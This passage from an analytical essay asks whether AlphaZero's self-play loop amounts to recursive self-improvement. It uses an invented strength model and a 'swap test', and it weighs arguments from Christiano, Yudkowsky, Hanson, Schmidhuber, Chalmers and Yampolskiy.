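An invented model shows why the loop's own progress can't stand in for this test. Suppose playing strength starts at 0 and can't exceed 5,000. Search closes half the distance between the current network and the ceiling, and training then recovers 80% of the gap between the network and the search. If *s* is the network's strength,

> teacher = s + 0.5 × (5,000 − s)
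>
> new s = s + 0.8 × (teacher − s)

In the first round the teacher's strength is 2,500 and the network reaches 2,000. The last column shows how an untrained network does after one round with each teacher.

| Round | Teacher | Network after training | Gain in this round | Untrained network after one round with this teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
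| 3 | 4,100 | 3,920 | 720 | 3,280 |
| 4 | 4,460 | 4,352 | 432 | 3,568 |

The third teacher easily passes the swap test, since an untrained network reaches 3,280 with it and only 2,000 with the first. The gains still fall by 40% every round because the student has less left to learn. Someone who looked only at the training curve might wrongly conclude that the improver was getting worse.

In the model, if the first teacher stayed frozen, the network would reach 2,000, then 2,400, then 2,480, and never pass 2,500. The robot policy that trained on data from the frozen first policy levelled off in a similar way, but it then got worse, which the model doesn't account for.

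Each teacher here beats the one before it, but the gains shrink instead of compounding. The untrained network's result rises by 800, then 480, then 288 from one teacher to the next.

In the model, search leads the network by 2,500 points in the first round but by only 540 in the fourth. Real loops don't follow these numbers. AlphaGo Zero's search was still more than 2,000 points ahead of its bare network after 40 days, so in Go the network never came close to matching the search it learned from.

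The weakest assumption is that an untrained network recovers 80% of any gap. A beginner may learn less from a grandmaster's games than from a decent club player's. The untrained network starts 4,100 points below the third teacher, compared with 2,500 below the first. The third teacher's student would still beat the first teacher's if it recovered more than 49% of its gap. If it recovered less, the stronger teacher would fail the test. Only the experiment can show which happens in chess or Go.

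## Whether a better teacher counts as a better improver

Suppose a laboratory runs the swap test on AlphaZero, and fresh networks learn much more from the late teacher than from the early one. Some people would call this small-scale recursive self-improvement, while others would say a fixed program had received better data.

### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's loop as two alternating steps. *Amplification* calls a weak policy many times to reach better decisions than a single call would. *Distillation* trains the policy to reach those decisions without the repeated calls. In AlphaGo Zero, the weak policy is the network and the amplification is tree search. A better network makes the search more powerful, so the network's training targets keep improving as the network does.

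The same method could work outside board games. A question-answering system could split a hard question into parts, answer each part with a separate call, and learn to give the combined answer in one step. It could then do the same with harder questions. Christiano was mainly interested in safety, and hoped to make a well-intentioned policy more capable by steps that keep it well-intentioned. But his description also gives a simple argument for counting a better teacher as a better improver. The amplified policy produces the training targets, and earlier rounds of the loop make that policy better.

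In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen made a similar argument about reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He said that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 finds the right answer after several false starts, the company can cut out the false starts and train the next model on the rest. Letting a model think for longer raises its score at once, but the benefit soon levels off. Further gains require a smarter model to guide the search, and in Gwern's account, training on the previous model's trimmed reasoning produces one.

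Gwern was inferring OpenAI's methods from public clues, and he acknowledged that this kind of training might give one big jump and then little more. He also discussed two routes to faster progress. A model can write better data for a fixed training program, or a later model can become good enough at AI research to change the program. Success at writing better data is weak evidence of the ability to improve the program, because solving more problems in a training set doesn't require skill at designing training programs.

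Yudkowsky describes AlphaGo's loop as a way to approximate a longer search. The network learns part of what a short search found, so the next short search can find some of what a deeper and wider one would. In the stone game, a search that tried every line of play would have found all the right moves without any training. On this reading, the loop stores the results of a fixed method so that later searches don't have to repeat the work.

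That description seems right, but it doesn't show that the improver stayed the same. No program can search every line of play in Go, so the moves it can find in practice depend on its stored results. A swap test also keeps the number of simulations fixed, and a teacher that finds better moves with the same 800 simulations is more useful to a student, wherever its advantage came from.

Yudkowsky also gives an example in which amplification fails. A Go network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then runs for another 200. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, this shortcut can't get much past that point, because nothing in the setup measures whether the moves win games. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, the rules of Go determine who won, and the teacher keeps improving only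 because it is repeatedly corrected against that fixed standard.

### The protected interpreter

The main argument against counting AlphaZero as a better improver predates the system. In 2008 Yudkowsky distinguished an optimizing process from the things it produces. A cat, for example, is far more complicated than the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it. Natural selection does build on its own products, since each adaptation makes others possible, but the adaptations don't rewrite the process of selection itself, which he called a "protected interpreter". He allowed a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution works and began a new era in the history of life.

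Progress can speed up even when the interpreter is protected from change. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that jumps from island to island. If good islands tend to lie near even better ones, the search can progress faster and faster without getting better at jumping.

AlphaZero's search code, loss function and optimizer are protected in this sense. The weights are harder to classify. Like the cat, they are a product of the process, but they also determine which positions the search explores and how it evaluates them. They therefore influence the process far more than most adaptations influence natural selection. In Hex, adding a network to plain search helped far more than doubling the number of simulations, so a large part of the teacher's strength is outside the protected code. The learning rule is entirely protected, because nothing the network learns can change how the program turns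 targets into new weights.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky did not treat AlphaGo Zero as a case of self-improvement. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to being far stronger than any human. He attributed this to a better and simpler design, and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", where "foom" means a sudden, very rapid rise in AI capability. He also described the training as Christiano-style amplification, so he and Christiano agreed about the mechanism.

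Over the two years, DeepMind's researchers put a lot of work into redesigning the program between versions. The program's progress is good evidence that capability can rise quickly, but it also shows why a rapid rise is poor evidence of recursion, since people were improving the improver throughout.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the original debate, replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, like sorting and linear regression, and that computer science already had many such tools that beat people at particular jobs. He argued that most real problems take complicated combinations of these tools, so one more success is little evidence of whether a small system could outgrow the rest of the world across the whole range of economic tasks. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

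Language models have weakened that reply, because a single network can now write programs, prove theorems and answer everyday requests. But Hanson's point about breadth still applies to AlphaZero, because a stronger Go network can help train another Go network but can improve little else.

### Distillation from a larger model

Using a stronger model as the teacher can improve training without any recursive self-improvement. Companies routinely do this through distillation, in which they train small models on the outputs of large ones. In the SEAL experiments, with the passages and the amount of training held fixed, Qwen2.5-7B learned more about a passage from GPT-4.1's statements than from those it wrote itself before training. GPT-4.1 was the better teacher, but it was a separate model, so Qwen had not recursively improved itself.

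The natural answer is that the improver was better but the system had not improved it. Sunehag's definition of positive recursive gain makes this distinction by requiring that a component already present in the old system helped to produce the new one. To check this, researchers rerun the round with only that component replaced. A second test replaces a component that the new system inherited, to find out whether that component makes the next improvement easier.

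Ordinary distillation fails the first test, since the small model had no part in making its teacher. The robot policies that trained on their own attempts come closer to passing, because the results got worse when the data came from the first policy instead of the latest one. AlphaZero would very probably pass, since a search guided by a random network would produce much worse targets.

Gwern's example is harder to judge because o1 and o3 are different models. If the system is one set of weights, o1 helped produce a different system. If the system is a company's line of models, it helped produce its own next member. The second definition seems reasonable, since AlphaZero's weights also change completely over a run. But under that definition, there is a loop only if each model helps build the next. A company that distils its largest model into a cheaper one for customers has no loop unless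 the cheaper model helps build the next large one.

Luo and colleagues offer a way to keep the credit in proportion. They separate three claims: that a system acts better, that something it produced helps a later learner, and that the learning procedure itself teaches better. For the second claim, the comparison is

> J(P(L₀; A)) against J(P(L₀))

where L₀ is a fresh learner, P is the training procedure, A is whatever earlier learning left behind, and J measures performance. For the third, researchers replace P with a new procedure P′ and give both the same learners. AlphaZero's late network fits the second claim naturally, with the network as A and the search and learning rule as P. This describes a better teacher without implying that the program has become better at designing teachers. It still leaves open whether P should include the network.

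### A machine with no unchangeable software

Every system depends on something it can't change, if only the laws of physics, so if any fixed layer rules out recursion, no system can qualify. That would exclude even the Gödel machine, a theoretical design in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) that has no unmodifiable software.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the initial code and the machine's goal, which takes the form of a utility function *u*. It has to prove roughly that

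> u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that the machine should not wait for one. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Some proofs could be fairly easy. For example, a rewrite that takes a second to make and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher is clearly worthwhile if the machine will run for years. The machine needn't calculate the exact utility of making or skipping the rewrite, as long as it can prove which is larger. Schmidhuber argues that the machine doesn't need separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on, because a proof that a change is useful must cover its effects on all later changes.

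The machine still can't change the rules its hardware follows, although it may build faster hardware. It can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It also can't adopt improvements whose value it can't prove, and in practice that might be nearly all of them.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a system to be able to rewrite every layer it runs on. That requirement would be useless because even a fully self-rewriting AI would fail it. He expected such an AI to rest on machine code at first and on physics after that, but he discounted those layers because they would do none of the optimizing. The question for AlphaZero is therefore whether it can change the parts that do the optimizing. Its fixed chips and programming language don't count against it, but its fixed search procedure, loss function and optimizer do.

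Schmidhuber's definition is close to this. He calls a learner's modifiable parts its policy, and whatever changes the policy a learning algorithm. The policy is self-modifying if the learning algorithm has modifiable parts that belong to the policy. Schmidhuber describes traditional learning algorithms as "hardwired", which suggests that he would call AlphaZero's hardwired too. But AlphaZero would technically meet his definition if its learning algorithm includes the search that produces the targets, because that search uses the network, which is modifiable and belongs to the policy. It would not meet the definition if the learning algorithm is only the loss and the optimizer.

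### Fixed rules that produce better learners

Another difficulty with the protected-interpreter argument is that a fixed process can produce a better optimizer than itself. Natural selection needs many generations to make even a small change, but it produced human engineers, who can design a complex machine in an afternoon. An observer who looked only at the rules of natural selection would have missed the most important change, which was the appearance of these faster designers.

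On a small scale, a recurrent network trained by a fixed rule can learn to solve new bandit problems in its memory. But the program usually wipes that memory, so the network loses what it learned. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about cats: a cat learns all its life, but its knowledge is lost when it dies, so cats' brains have had little cumulative effect. People use language to pass on much of what they learn.

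Unchanged outer code is therefore weak evidence that no part of the system has become a better improver. AlphaZero has little room for such a change because its network only evaluates positions and suggests moves. There is much more room when a language model writes problems, judges answers or chooses training settings. In SEAL, for example, the outer loop was a fixed form of expert iteration, but the model inside it got better at choosing how to train itself.

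*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives conflicting answers on whether AlphaZero counts as recursive self-improvement. Its main test is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement, and AlphaZero's new weights do that in every round. But the survey also classes systems with largely fixed outer rules as "direct precursors" to recursive self-improvement, which would exclude AlphaZero. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by distinguishing between building an effective improver and making its rules editable, since a loop can do either without the other.

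### Extendible methods and loops with a ceiling

In *The Singularity* (2010), which analyses Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people or machines can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. His example is machine learning, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because improving how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

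AlphaZero's method has proved very extendible in this sense. Wu's changes greatly reduced the compute needed for self-play in Go, and KataGo's developers got past a plateau by lowering the learning rate. But people made these extensions, while a single run extends only its training, within limits its designers set.

The game sets one limit, because nothing can beat perfect play. The effects of the search budget and the network are less obvious. Christiano describes the loop as converging towards a *fixed point*, a policy that amplification no longer changes. In the stone game, that policy is perfect play. A search that tries only two moves can reach it, because the table copies every target exactly. A small search can therefore slow a loop without lowering the level of play it eventually reaches.

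A real network copies its targets imperfectly, so it can stop improving while the search still finds better moves. At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was still far weaker than the search, which would still have changed its policy considerably. A larger network might copy the search results more closely, and a longer search might find further improvements, but the designers have to make these changes because the training loop can't.

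The method is extendible, but the self-play loop doesn't extend it, which leaves a gap in any argument from AlphaZero to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument requires that the systems a method produces be good at creating further systems. He allows this ability to be narrower than general intelligence, such as skill at programming, as long as better programmers can create programs that are better programmers still. Chess skill helps create more chess skill, but only inside a program that somebody else has written.

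He calls a capacity *self-amplifying* if systems that have more of it can create systems with proportionately more. The invented model in which search closes half the distance to a ceiling of 5,000 fails this test. Its first network has a strength of 2,000 and produces one of 3,200. The second network is 1.6 times as strong as the first, so it would have to produce one of 1.6 × 3,200 = 5,120, which is above the ceiling, but it produces one of only 3,920.

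But the result depends on how we measure strength. If we use 1 divided by the distance to the ceiling, every network in the model is 1.67 times as good as the one before. Chalmers acknowledges that such an argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, and asks for a measure that fits our ordinary idea of the capacity. Distance to a ceiling is a poor choice by that standard, because it makes the last few points before perfect play look enormous.

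### What counts as the improver, and whether gains must grow

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from two independent choices. The first is which part of the system to call the improver. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's early work, where it meant expanding a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task. A chess program that memorizes more openings clearly improves only its performance. The distinction is less clear in AlphaZero, because the same weights play the games and guide the search that trains their successors.

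*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which improvements from one cycle must contribute to the capacity for more. This definition doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself, and the loop may include people and computing equipment. AlphaZero easily meets it within a single game. Pu and colleagues would exclude AlphaZero because they require a system to revise the function that governs its updates. Chen and colleagues call the improver "the procedure that proposes changes", which could mean the search code alone or the search together with its network.

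It seems most defensible to say that AlphaZero improves its teacher but not its learning rule. A network from late in training can make the teacher better, but the program doesn't learn how to design a teacher. Calling the whole loop "fixed" ignores this improvement, which is often large, while calling it recursive self-improvement without qualification wrongly suggests that AlphaZero can redesign the process.

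The second choice is whether the gains have to grow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and whose improvements grow over time. Designing a better kind of memory would count, but buying more memory doesn't. By this standard, neither AlphaZero nor any loop that levels off qualifies, even if each teacher beats the last.

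Yampolskiy's example of a process that falls short is a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. AlphaZero never rewrites its own code, yet it keeps improving for hundreds of thousands of updates. Access to its own code is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to keep improving.

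Chalmers treats shrinking gains as an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If each generation's improvement is half the last, starting at 10%, the total never exceeds about 21%. Such a system could still pass a swap test in every generation. Han and colleagues require the later improver to produce a positive gain as well as beat the earlier one. If the earlier improver makes a system 5 points worse and the later one makes it 2 points worse, the later one wins the comparison but fails this requirement.
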